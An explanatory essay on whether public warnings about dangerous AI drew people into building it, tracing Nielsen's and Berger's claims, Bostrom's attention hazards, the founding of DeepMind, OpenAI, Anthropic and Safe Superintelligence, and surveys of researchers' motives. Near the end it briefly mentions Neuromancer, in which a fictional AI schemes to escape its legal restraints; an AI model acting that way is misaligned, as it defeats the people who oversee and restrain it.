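# Can warnings about dangerous AI attract people to building it?

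## What would it mean for a warning to attract people to building AI?

For about sixty years, scientists and philosophers, recently joined by the heads of AI companies, have issued risk warnings, which are public messages that advanced artificial intelligence could cause severe harm, up to human extinction. Most of these people hope to slow the technology down or make it safer. Some observers suspect that the warnings also attract people to building AI, because an ambitious listener may conclude mainly that AI is powerful and within reach.

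In January 2021, the quantum physicist Michael Nielsen wrote on Twitter that many of the most talented people he knew who were building AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work) seemed to have "gotten interested in part due to AI safety arguments". He thought this had probably sped up progress toward AGI and, as far as he could tell, had done little to make the systems safer. Issawiki's page *Unintended consequences of AI safety advocacy argument against AI safety* reproduces these tweets and another in which he credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with this influence.

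Later that year Alexander Berger raised the point in a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Alexander Berger on improving global health and wellbeing*. Berger was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety work and which he described as by far the largest philanthropic funder of work aimed at the long-term future. He gave it as an example of how well-meant efforts to raise awareness of a risk might have done harm, and said he had not seen effective altruists (a movement of people trying to work out how to do the most good) grapple with it much. He added that he was not saying that Nielsen was right or that the result was clearly bad.

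Berger's paraphrase makes a stronger claim than the tweets on Issawiki. He says Nielsen thought effective altruists' worry about AI had caused the creation of DeepMind and OpenAI. The tweets name no company, and say only that people became interested "in part" because of such worry. Berger may have had other tweets in mind. Still, becoming interested in a subject is very different from founding a company, and loose talk about warnings tends to ignore the difference.

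### The warnings and the vocabulary

*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in the 1960s that a machine cleverer than any person could design still cleverer machines. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. That sentence is already both a warning about the machine and a case for building it. In 1993 the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge raised the possibility of human extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky began writing about the danger around 2000, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought it to a wide audience.

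Warnings from famous people followed. *Superintelligence FAQ* lists Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk. Musk called superintelligence "our greatest existential threat" and gave $10 million to study the danger. Some of the people giving warnings were also building AI, including Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, cites a 2015 essay by Altman among the statements of concern.

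AGI has no sharp boundary. In the podcast episode AXRP's *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), Ngo defined it as AI that performs about as well as humans on a wide range of tasks, and conceded that this was not very precise. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, and the work of building them. The main effect of capabilities work is to make AI more powerful, for example by finding a cheaper way to train a large model. The main aim of safety work is to prevent AI from causing serious harm, for example by testing a model for dangerous abilities. A builder is anyone who does, funds or leads capabilities work.

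Capabilities work is defined by its effect and safety work by its aim, so one piece of work can be both. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, calls the split a "false dichotomy". One of his examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a chatbot's answers and the model is trained to give the kind they rate highly. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, pioneered the method. It also made ChatGPT well behaved enough to become popular, which drew a great deal of money and talent into the race for superintelligence. On this view, someone who takes a safety job because of a warning may still speed up AI. Nielsen exempts safety work that companies have little reason to pay for, such as governance and defences against dangerous technologies, so he would not count everyone who takes a safety job as helping to build AI.

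### Four routes from a warning to a builder

The simplest way a warning can attract people is by making AI more salient, so that it comes to mind more readily and seems more worth their attention. A gifted student choosing between physics and biology hears that AI might decide the fate of humanity, and starts reading about it. The warning gives the student a reason to look into AI, even if the student doesn't find the danger thrilling or believe in it. Nielsen's acquaintances may well have been drawn to AI this way, though his tweets are too short to tell.

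Danger or prohibition can also make a thing more desirable in itself. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) gives the example of Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, a book he found rather dull, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Psychologists would suspect reactance, the urge to regain a freedom that a ban or a pushy message seems to threaten. With AI, the attraction may have more to do with power than with defiance. *Superintelligence FAQ* quotes Legg describing superintelligent AI as both "something approaching absolute power" and "the number one risk for this century". It seems hard to explain that risk without mentioning the power.

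Other people become builders because they accept the warning completely. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Somebody is going to build superintelligence whatever anyone else does.
2. Whoever builds it first will settle how things go for everyone.
3. A careful builder would settle it better than a careless one.
4. So careful people should build it, and quickly.

Yudkowsky's early career is an example. He founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build safe advanced AI. He expected the first AI able to rewrite itself to have "nearly absolute physical power over our world", at least in potential, and he thought the existence of that power was unavoidable. The open question for him was whether the machine would be friendly. Burden et al. recount that the institute later gave up trying to create or hasten advanced AI and turned to the safety problems instead,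 so the same premises can also lead a person to stop building. The case for building depends largely on the claim that such AI is inevitable, which does not follow from its being dangerous. A listener who thinks that governments could stop the race has no reason to join it on these grounds. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) criticises leading proponents of AI for taking inevitability for granted, and cites Altman's announcement that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI.

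Warnings can also attract rivals. A government or competing firm that hears how much power superintelligence would confer learns that there is something to win, and perhaps that somebody else is close to winning it. In 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. One of them told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that part of the motive was "to sort of wake up the world", given that Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, were already talking about building such systems within a few years. But a public warning also reaches defence ministries and investors, and its writers cannot control whom it alerts.

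These recruits differ in what they have to believe. The curious student needs to believe almost nothing. A rival has to believe in AI's power but can dismiss the danger, while someone who hopes to build it carefully has to believe in the power, the danger, and their own carefulness. Warnings that recruit people by drawing their attention to AI should become less effective as the technology becomes familiar, because someone who already hears about AI every day learns little from being told that it matters. The argument for building it first does not have this limit, and might even become more persuasive as the goal seems closer.

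### Attention without a method

Three years before he published *Superintelligence*, Bostrom named part of this an "information hazard", which he defined as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He sorted these hazards by what people pass on. Specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon, create a data hazard. A general idea without the details, such as using fission to make a bomb, creates an idea hazard, because a capable developer can work out the rest. An attention hazard arises when merely drawing attention to a potent idea or piece of data increases risk, even though it is already "known".

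A warning can help an adversary by narrowing the search for effective ways to do harm. There are countless ways to do harm, so finding the most effective one is an enormous task. Suppose a country's experts debate at length how to defend against viral attacks. An adversary can infer that viruses would probably be more effective than conventional explosives, and the better the experts focus on their country's worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to the adversary. Secrecy can fail too, because an adversary who notices the concealment may conclude that the idea is valuable.

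An attention hazard can point people toward something dangerous without giving them the method. Nielsen (in the 2025 essay) gives an example. Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that one way to build a bomb was so easy that he would rather not describe it. Taylor didn't reveal the method, but McPhee published the remark, and it prompted at least two people to develop plausible designs of their own. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built them, perhaps because fissile material is hard to get.

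Most warnings about AI risk resemble Taylor's remark in this respect. Bostrom's best-known scenario, in which a superintelligent machine assigned to make paperclips converts the whole planet into a factory, contains nothing that would help an engineer train a model. If such stories have sped up AI development, they did so by drawing people and money to it. Bostrom's concept doesn't fit this case exactly, because his adversary means harm and most AI builders do not. Whether extra attention to AI counts as a hazard therefore depends on whether more building makes a catastrophe more likely. Bostrom acknowledged in 2011 that efforts to think about existential risk might do more harm than good, though he said that one likes to believe otherwise.

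### Interest, careers, companies and money

A warning can attract people to AI in ways that differ greatly in importance. Some readers only become interested, which is common and doesn't directly change the pace of AI. Others change career, a very few found a company, and a few others have the money to fund one. A founder or large funder can create hundreds of jobs that ordinary career-changers then fill, so a warning that moved only a handful of such people could matter a great deal. Musk gave $10 million to the study of the danger and later co-founded OpenAI. Jaan Tallinn, an early funder of safety work, contacted several AI companies, including DeepMind, because he thought they should know the safety argument.

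Warnings also draw people into AI safety. According to Burden et al., the attention that *Superintelligence* and the advances in AI attracted was "a rallying cry for research talent and funding" in that field. In his 2023 notes, Nielsen argues that a more detailed case for catastrophe can create risk by filling in steps toward it, and that a strong enough case can avert catastrophe by changing what people do. He sees these claims as compatible, and they are, so counting the builders a warning recruited isn't enough to determine whether it did harm.

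Suppose, as in an example from Berger's interview, that one in every 1,000 people who start thinking about the far future would like to end it, and that ending it is 1,000 times easier than protecting it. The 999 protectors then add 999 units of safety and the one destroyer removes 1,000, so the campaign that got them all thinking has done slightly more harm than good. People who build AI aren't trying to end the future, and their multiplier is surely nowhere near 1,000, but the same reasoning applies. If a warning sends *s* people into safety work for every one it sends into building, it makes things worse only when one builder adds more than *s* times as much danger as one safety worker removes. Any people the warning deters from building add to its benefit. Nielsen's tweets amount to a guess, without figures, that builders have had the larger effect so far.

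### Why "I read the warning, then joined" proves little

Whether a warning caused someone to become an AI builder depends on what they would have done without it, which nobody observes. A builder can truthfully report reading a book about the dangers of AI before taking the job, but the book may still have made no difference.

Timing makes it hard to tell whether a warning attracted people to building AI. *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, two years into a run of breakthroughs in neural networks that were already drawing people into the field. A student who read Bostrom that year was probably also reading about computers that had taught themselves to play Atari games. In addition, people who are already fascinated by machine intelligence are more likely to read about its dangers and to work on it, so reading and building would go together even if the reading had no effect.

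Nielsen's sample is also skewed, because he was describing people he knew who were working on AGI, which excludes anyone the same arguments had scared away. For example, suppose 1,000 people read a warning, and 30 of them would have become builders anyway. The warning deters 10 of those 30 and persuades 5 others to become builders. That leaves 25 builders, all of whom read the warning before joining. An observer who meets only builders will conclude that the warning drew many people into the field, when it actually attracted 5 and deterred 10.

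Testimony is also shaky evidence because people reconstruct their motives afterwards, and wanting to make AI safe is a more flattering reason for taking a well-paid job than enjoying the problems or having friends there. Several influences usually act together, as Nielsen acknowledges with "in part", and any one of them might have been enough. Even where a warning did change someone's career, it may not have sped up AI as a whole, because another applicant would have taken the job. This is less of a concern for founders and major funders, who are harder to replace.

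The claim can still be tested. Berger said his foundation could not observe the counterfactual for its spending on criminal justice reform either, but could still ask whether the state of the world was consistent with the grants having worked. If the American prison population had grown after five years, that would have raised questions. The claim about warnings can be checked in the same modest way. If warnings have recruited many builders, people in the field should often mention them when asked how they got there, and people who happen to see a warning should become more interested in AI work than similar people who do not.

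## Did warnings about AI help to start the leading AI companies?

Alexander Berger's version of the claim, that worry about AI caused the creation of DeepMind and OpenAI, has support from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. On 3 February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky, now famous for warning that superintelligence would kill everyone, had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He credited Yudkowsky with getting "many of us" interested in AGI, helping DeepMind to find money when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and being "critical in the decision to start openai". Smoking Robot's *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted* (2023) reproduces the post in full, and DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, a syndicated New York Times profile of Yudkowsky, quotes the claim about OpenAI.

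Altman knows better than most people why OpenAI began, but his post is weak evidence that a warning led to it. He wrote it more than seven years later about Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of companies like his, and may have meant to annoy him. The two men also seem not to have known each other when OpenAI started. Yudkowsky wrote in December 2022 that, as far as he could remember, they had never met, and the selfie of them that TIME (2023) describes dates from the following February. So any influence in 2015 probably came through Yudkowsky's writing or through other people. Altman also didn't say which of Yudkowsky's ideas had the effect. Yudkowsky was trying to speed up the arrival of superintelligence before he began warning about it, so an early reader could have picked up the excitement, the fear or both.

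### An introduction for DeepMind

The claim about DeepMind is the easiest to check because it concerns a single introduction. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded the company in London in 2010. Legg was the link to Yudkowsky's circle. Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute had given him a $10,000 prize for his doctoral work on superintelligent machines, and he had helped to popularise the term AGI in the early 2000s. He and Hassabis met in 2009, when Legg was a researcher at University College London. TBPN Digest (2026), summarising an interview with Hassabis's biographer Sebastian Mallaby, says they met at a lecture on AI safety.

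They then went to America to look for money. According to Millicosm's *Book Review*, which retells the story from Mallaby's biography, *The Infinity Machine*, Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected machines to overtake humans, and introduced him to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky introduced the pair to the venture capitalist Peter Thiel, who became DeepMind's first major investor.

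So Altman was right that Yudkowsky helped DeepMind to get funded, but it is much less clear that a warning did. According to UX Magazine's *Inside The Infinity Machine*, Hassabis was already thinking about how to build intelligence as a teenager at Cambridge in 1994. Yudkowsky was then fourteen or fifteen and had not yet warned anyone about AI. *Book review*, a LessWrong essay on the biography, quotes Mallaby as writing that Hassabis was "never part of the Singularity crowd". Thiel seems to have had a different motive. The same essay reports that he was comfortable investing in 2010 partly because hardly anyone else would, and that by late 2012 he refused to put in more because AI had become too expensive and too mainstream. A public alarm about AI would probably not have attracted him.

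Safety arguments probably mattered more to Legg than to the other founders, since he has called AI the number one risk of this century. But he too had worked at an AI start-up before his doctorate, so it's hard to argue that fear brought him into the field.

In 2010 Yudkowsky thought that a badly designed superintelligence would be a disaster, but he still hoped that somebody would build a good one. New Statesman (2025) divides his thinking into three stages. As a young man he was ecstatic about the superhuman minds he had read about in Vernor Vinge's work. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who met the teenage Yudkowsky, told the New York Times that he seemed to think he was the only person clever enough to create AGI. Later Yudkowsky admitted that AI might turn out malign but thought that people could align it with human values. He became the leading prophet of doom only more recently. By 2010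 he was well into the second stage.

People came to the Summit mainly because superhuman machines excited them, and Yudkowsky got to know both scientists and funders through it. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, two critics of the AGI companies, also argue that people pursue AGI because of its promise. In their paper *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they argue that much of this motivation comes from the Anglo-American eugenics tradition and its visions of utopia. One can doubt that origin and still accept that, in 2010, the hope of utopia was a stronger attraction than the fear of extinction.

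Without the introduction, Hassabis would probably have kept looking for money, perhaps for some time, because AGI was a disreputable subject. But by early 2014, Google, Facebook and Elon Musk all wanted to buy the company. A reasonable guess is that the introduction saved DeepMind two or three years. That mattered more than it might seem, because OpenAI's founders started their company largely in response to DeepMind.

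### OpenAI and the fear of Google

If warnings helped to create OpenAI, they probably did so mostly through Musk. He had invested in DeepMind, and in early 2014 he tried to buy it, allegedly to safeguard it for humanity, but DeepMind chose Google. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out that summer, so it can't have given Musk the idea of owning an AI laboratory, though it may well have added to his alarm.

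Musk testified in April 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI, that his fears crystallised at a 2015 meeting with Larry Page, the co-founder of Google (Roytburg 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). Page predicted that AI would bring utopia, and when Musk raised the danger, Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital forms of life. Musk told the court that OpenAI owed its existence to that insult. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* adds that, by Musk's account, Page said it would be fine if AI wiped out all humans so long as the AI survived. Musk said he asked himself what the opposite of Google would be, and decided on an open-source non-profit.

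This is Musk's memory of a private quarrel, and a founding story about saving humanity helped his legal case. He was asking for more than $150 billion in damages, claiming that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had stolen a charity. Still, his story has some support. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that, according to pretrial evidence, Musk and Altman agreed in 2015 to build AI more responsibly and safely than Google and Facebook. Even in Musk's version, fear alone did not make him build. He had been afraid for some time, but he acted on the argument that a careful builder should get there first only after concluding that the person most likely to build superintelligence did not share his fear.

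Altman's blog posts of early 2015 contain most of the same argument. In the first, he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence and recommended Bostrom's book. In the second, he asked governments to regulate it by monitoring companies' progress, requiring safeguards such as computers with no connection to the outside world, and funding a lot of safety research. He also wanted the rules to slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys, because he thought a lot would depend on the first such machine. The posts contain no plan to build one himself, but by December he had co-founded a company to do so.

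If Altman remembers correctly, he wanted to build AGI before he warned the public about it, so fear after reading Bostrom may not fully explain why he founded OpenAI. He told Bloomberg, as Fortune (2025) reports, that in 2014 people were afraid to talk to him "because I was saying I wanted to start an AGI effort". He had also been a student in Stanford's AI laboratory. In a note to the second post, he wrote that neural networks had done better than he expected, and mentioned programs that could caption photographs of complicated scenes and beat people at video games the programs had never seen before. Those results would have excited him even if nobody had written a book about extinction.

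Altman's later explanations vary with the occasion. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, the interviewer asked for his personal motive, leaving aside safety and the good of humanity. Altman started with a belief about building AGI that he said he had held since before OpenAI. In court in May 2026, he said that part of the reason for starting OpenAI was to keep AGI out of any one person's control, however good that person's intentions. That answer was also a convenient criticism of Musk. Both answers are compatible with the tweet about Yudkowsky, who could have got Altman interested in AGI years before Bostrom's book.

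Altman also said, in an interview that Barchart quotes, that "we got very close to not starting OpenAI." AGI sounded crazy, DeepMind seemed impossibly far ahead, and he had a good job running Y Combinator, the start-up investor. He called the year of deliberation "coin flippy". When a decision is that close, almost any influence toward starting the company may have been necessary, so Yudkowsky could have been "critical" without being especially important. Musk's money and the arrival of Ilya Sutskever, one of the best-known researchers in neural networks, could have been critical too.

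Musk's part would have been hard to replace. He gave OpenAI at least $38 million, and Altman has called him a "talent magnet" in its early days (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk is a 'jerk' but was a 'talent magnet' for OpenAI*). A DeepMind safety meeting also seems to have helped. In 2015 Musk and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman attended a gathering of DeepMind's safety board at SpaceX, where they heard DeepMind's plans. Mallaby writes that they "used what they had heard to double-cross" Hassabis. The Council on Foreign Relations' page on *The Infinity Machine* (2026) says Mallaby had "unprecedented access", and his account sounds like Hassabis's side of the story. If it is even roughly right, a meeting DeepMind held to keep AI safe also informed its next competitor.

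The trial did not settle why anyone founded OpenAI. KTVU's *Live updates* report that on 18 May 2026 the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict. Musk said he would appeal.

The testimony included an unusually direct description of how fear of AI can turn into haste. Josh Achiam, now OpenAI's chief futurist, described a staff meeting in February 2018 at which Musk explained why he was leaving. It sounded to Achiam as though Musk "wanted to race towards AGI" because he was very worried that somebody else would get it and do the wrong thing with it. Achiam objected that this was unsafe, and Musk called him a jackass. Five years later Musk launched xAI, a for-profit competitor. Achiam is not neutral, because he has a stake in OpenAI worth more than $50 million, but he was describing a public meeting with many witnesses.

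It seems more likely than not that OpenAI would not have started in 2015 without people who took AI risk seriously. Musk would have had no obvious reason to fund a non-profit rival to Google if he had not been alarmed about AI. Altman might have started something later with other money, perhaps as an ordinary company from the outset.

### Builders who left to build more carefully

The founders of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence were already building AI when warnings, or their own experience, led them to move from one frontier AI company to another. The two companies are sometimes listed among those that warnings created, and in one way they are the clearest examples, because their founders said safety was their reason to build.

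Seven former leaders of OpenAI started Anthropic in 2021, with Dario Amodei in charge. He had known the warnings about AI for years. Altman thanked him in particular for reading drafts of the 2015 posts, and after the quarrel with Musk, Amodei gave Achiam a jackass-shaped trophy inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety". Though he was worried about AI, he had also sped it up by leading much of the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that made OpenAI well known.

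If Amodei and his colleagues had not cared about safety, most of them would presumably have kept building large models at OpenAI or at Google, where Amodei once worked. The number of people building them would have been about the same. But starting Anthropic added a company, and it brought in more money because investors who had missed OpenAI could now invest in something similar. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) argues that the departures also removed the strongest and most experienced group inside OpenAI pressing for safety to be part of a system's design rather than a filter added afterwards. If so, some of the safety that Anthropic gained was lost from OpenAI.

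A cautious company can speed up its rivals without releasing anything, as Anthropic seems to have done in 2022. It had built a chatbot but had not put it on sale. According to the LessWrong essay on Mallaby's book, OpenAI heard a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release the chatbot, and rushed out ChatGPT. A rumour about Google might have had the same result. Before ChatGPT, the leading companies had been fairly careful about releasing new models. Mallaby thinks they lost their incentives to go gradually once the public took to ChatGPT, and five months after its release Hassabis told him, "This is wartime".

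Sutskever had been one of the main figures in neural networks for a dozen years when he left OpenAI and co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. *Ilya Sutskever*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, quotes him as saying that the company's first product would be safe superintelligence and that it would "not do anything else up until then". Investors put in $1 billion that September and $2 billion more the following March, at a reported valuation of $32 billion, which the wiki attributes largely to his reputation. It seems very unlikely that he would have given up AI research if nobody had warned him about it. His concern about safety probably determined what sort of company he founded, and perhaps led him to found one instead of taking a job at Google or Meta. The company's name implies that other people's superintelligence might be unsafe, but this evidently did not put investors off.

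### Did these companies speed AI up?

By 2012 neural networks could attract investment without philosophers' warnings. That year Sutskever, Alex Krizhevsky and their supervisor Geoffrey Hinton trained one that beat its competitors by a wide margin at recognising objects in photographs. Google soon hired all three, and Facebook set up its own laboratory. Both companies also tried to buy DeepMind, and neither was motivated by fear of human extinction. Facebook offered more, but Hassabis chose Google because it credibly promised enough computing power and because Mark Zuckerberg did not see AI as more important than virtual reality or 3D printing.

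A warning about AI may have little to do with a scientist's decision to work on it, even when he agrees with the warning. Bostrom once asked Hinton why he was doing research that he expected political systems to use to terrorise people. "I could give you the usual arguments," Hinton replied, but "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

Without warnings about AI risk, Google would still have had plenty of money, chips and talented people, and it would surely have kept training larger networks. It would probably have been slower to release them. According to TBPN Digest's summary of Mallaby's account, OpenAI launched first and forced Google to follow, and Hassabis admitted that the public had tolerated chatbots that make things up far better than Google had expected. Microsoft also entered the race through OpenAI. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, testified that Google's advances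 were leaving Microsoft behind and that Microsoft wanted insight into where AI was going. Microsoft's motive was commercial, but it needed a partner, and OpenAI existed partly because of worry about the dangers of AI.

Nobody knows how much time this saved. A year or two seems plausible, and five seems too many, given how quickly other laboratories copied large language models once somebody had shown that they worked. Mallaby leans toward the view that some race was inevitable. The LessWrong essay disagrees. It notes that countries more hostile to each other than America and China have signed treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, and so rejects the argument that rivalry with China made restraint nearly impossible. On that view, Musk and Altman set off the race for reasons unrelated to China, and without OpenAI there might have been a real chance of slower development. The treaty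 comparison is not very reassuring, though, since governments agreed to limit nuclear weapons only after several of them had built some.

### The case for worried founders

Many people who accept that these companies sped up AI still think the companies did more good than harm. They argue that somebody was going to lead the field, and that companies that take catastrophe seriously are better leaders than hedge funds or companies that sell advertising.

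There is some evidence that warnings about AI helped to start the leading AI companies. When Google bought DeepMind, DeepMind's founders insisted that Google keep the technology out of weapons and set up an independent committee to oversee AGI. Zico Kolter, a safety researcher on OpenAI's board, testified that about 200 people at the company work on safety and that in his experience it had not put profit first. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that Anthropic argued in 2026 that the world should be able to slow or pause work on the most advanced AI. An ordinary software company would probably not argue for this about its own product.

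A more technical argument for starting early is based on computer chips, which have improved steadily for decades. If nobody had trained large language models until 2030, the first people to try would have had far better chips and might have gone from weak systems to dangerous ones in months, with little time to study anything in between. Starting early gave researchers several extra years with systems too weak to do much damage. But it also brought better chips sooner, because money poured into Nvidia and its suppliers after ChatGPT. The extra years help only if safety researchers learn enough in them to make up for dangerous systems arriving sooner, and nobody has shown that they do.

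The companies have also kept their promises poorly. Mallaby acknowledges that Hassabis has not fully kept the commitment about weapons. In TBPN Digest's summary, Hassabis described himself to Mallaby as succeeding as an inventor of AI but failing as its steward. The Wire's review of the biography counts DeepMind's independent panel for its health work and OpenAI's non-profit board among a series of failed experiments in governance. Altman argued in court that shifting to a for-profit structure was the only way for OpenAI to raise the money it needed. He may be right, but that means a founder's good intentions mattered less than the cost of computers. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) took the testimony to show how hard it is for any AI leader to claim the moral high ground.

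Even decisions the companies made for safety could bring in competitors. In 2020 OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 over the internet but kept the model private. *Pathways to AGI* notes that OpenAI presented this as a safety measure and that it was also the company's most consequential commercial decision. The paper treats every later model with downloadable weights, including Meta's, as effectively a response to that decision. This is surely too strong, since Meta had its own business reasons, but keeping GPT-3 private plausibly encouraged other people to make their own models.

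Hassabis had hoped to gather the best scientists in one secluded place to build superintelligence together, with no rivals to hurry them. Musk did not trust Google with that project, so he and Altman started OpenAI. Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI to start Anthropic, Musk left and later started xAI, and Sutskever left to start Safe Superintelligence. People who believe that someone careful should build AI first have a reason to start another company whenever they distrust the existing ones, and others may distrust the new company in turn. Yudkowsky has said that OpenAI's launch badly damaged humanity's chances of survival, and his case is better than the company's defenders usually allow. DeepMind's founders could fairly say in 2010 that they were getting ahead of a race, but this was much harder to say in 2015, when the race was already under way.

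### The people who heard the warnings and built nothing

These founders, like the builders Nielsen knew, are a skewed sample of the people who heard the warnings. Almost none of the people Musk warned, who included Barack Obama, started an AI company. Musk testified that he met Obama in 2015 because he "really just wanted to warn him about AI", and that he talked about AI safety to "anyone and everyone" (Axios, *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, 2026).

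Founding stories can still show how much a single recruit may matter. If OpenAI would not have existed in 2015 without Musk's alarm, the warnings had a very large effect, even if they also put off thousands of other people. To cancel that effect, they would have had to stop somebody from founding a company of similar importance. That may have happened, but it would be hard to detect, because a company that was never founded leaves no records like the emails that courts have released.

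## How did people who work on AI first become interested in it?

Most people who work on AI have neither founded nor funded a company. The obvious way to find out whether warnings attracted them is to ask how they got started. If warnings recruited many of them, a fair number should mention Bostrom, Yudkowsky or an article about extinction.

Hardly anyone seems to have asked AI researchers what first interested them in the field, at least on a large scale, though many people have surveyed them about other things. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has polled authors at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. The third round, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), drew 2,778 responses, and *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers a further round in 2024. Most of the questions are about when machines will match people and how that will turn out. At University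 College London, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,260 researchers about risks, benefits and responsibilities for *What are AI researchers worried about?*. They describe three other opinion surveys, of 2,352 AI scientists, 1,013 experts and 475 members of the field's main American association. Any of these teams could have added a question about how people became interested in AI.

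Anthropic has polled its own staff. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of them expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. More than half think that by then AI could do at least 80% of their current work, compared with 5% of American workers. Warnings could have led staff to believe that AI will soon be extremely powerful, but so could a few months of working at Anthropic. The main findings don't show what staff believed before they applied.

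### Puzzles, ribbons and gold

*Optimists at Heart* (Cook, 2022) is the closest thing to a survey of motives, though it is small and covers people who study AI in games. Cook contacted 114 researchers with recent conference papers and received 27 replies. He first asked them to explain in their own words why they had written a recent paper, so that his later questions would not suggest an answer. About half mentioned personal interest. Some were studying games they had played for decades. Others wanted industry to adopt their work or wanted to do something new.

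Cook then asked the game-AI researchers to score particular motives from 1 to 5. Personal interest averaged 4.7, the highest score in the survey, and commercialisation averaged 1.93, the lowest. Cook borrows the sociologist Alice Lam's division of scientists' motives into "puzzles" (curiosity), "ribbons" (prestige) and "gold" (money). The answers suggest that game-AI researchers are motivated mostly by curiosity.

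Cook advises readers to treat the numbers as anecdotal. He also notes that scientists dislike admitting to financial motives, so the score for money is probably too low. He asked why people do their present work, which may have little to do with why they entered the field. Someone could have entered AI after reading about extinction and then written a paper on card games because a supervisor suggested it. Still, the motives Cook lists do not include fear of AI or a wish to make it safer.

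Researchers' own stories are more relevant, though they don't come from a random sample. Del Prado collected sixteen of them for Business Insider in *HUMAN BRAINS ARE TOO PUNY*. Some researchers had loved computers all their lives, some hoped AI would solve serious problems, and some wanted to make their favourite science fiction real. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, traced his interest to reading Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a popular book connecting mathematics, art, music and computing, in high school. "When I read that, I was hooked," he said. How to build an intelligent machine seemed to him as deep a mystery as the origin of the universe.

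Muhammad Malik said on I'm a Scientist (2024), a website where scientists answer questions from school pupils, that he had always been fascinated by the idea of making computers think and learn as people do.

These accounts are not fully reliable. A scientist writing for schoolchildren wants to make science sound exciting, and is unlikely to mention money as a motive. Etzioni was also recalling something that had happened decades earlier, and people who have told a story about themselves many times tend to remember the story rather than the event. But it isn't clear that either problem hides an influence from warnings. As the opening section noted, a person in a well-paid AI job might be glad to say that concern for humanity led them there. The most flattering answer probably depends on where one works. Curiosity is a respectable motive for a professor, while at Anthropic it may look better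 to have come for safety. A survey that covered only one kind of workplace could therefore overstate or understate the influence of warnings.

### Asimov's robots and the real Susan Calvin

Science fiction might have exposed future researchers to warnings about AI long before Bostrom did. In a pilot study, *What AI researchers read*, Sarah Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard interviewed twenty AI researchers in Britain about what they read for pleasure. They conclude that literature plays a part in six areas of the field, including career choice, the choice of research topic and thinking about ethics.

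The evidence on careers is limited. *Tell me what you read (or watch)* (Dillon, 2022) describes one interviewee for whom Isaac Asimov's robot stories were a key influence. The interviewee wanted to become an expert in cognitive robotics, "the real Susan Calvin".

Whether being drawn to AI by Asimov's robot stories counts as recruitment by a warning depends on how one reads them. Asimov was tired of stories in which a robot destroys its maker, and gave his own robots built-in laws that forbid them to harm people. In many of the stories, the laws produce strange behaviour that nobody intended, and Calvin, the robot psychologist at the company that makes the robots, works out why. The stories therefore contain a caution, since even well-designed safety rules go wrong. But the danger is usually a puzzle that a clever specialist can solve, and the specialist has an enviable job. Few readers would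 conclude that people shouldn't build robots, and a young reader could easily come away wanting to build them or to study why they misbehave, which today would be safety work.

Many interviewees also talked about darker stories, such as *Frankenstein* and *The Terminator*. Dillon says that such stories sometimes influence researchers, but that researchers also have to deal with them when talking to the public, often by explaining why real AI is nothing like that. The stories seem to irritate researchers more than attract them. William Gibson's *Neuromancer*, in which an artificial intelligence schemes to escape its legal restraints, made one team want a cooler interface. A major British research centre has two communal areas named after Asimov and Iain M. Banks, whose Culture novels describe a pleasant civilisation run by enormously intelligent machines.

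Vernor Vinge warned in 1993 that superhuman machines might end the human race. Dillon mentions him for his earlier novella *True Names*, which influenced people working on virtual reality. Vinge could inspire technologists with his fiction and alarm them with his essays, and it would be hard to tell afterwards which work had which effect.

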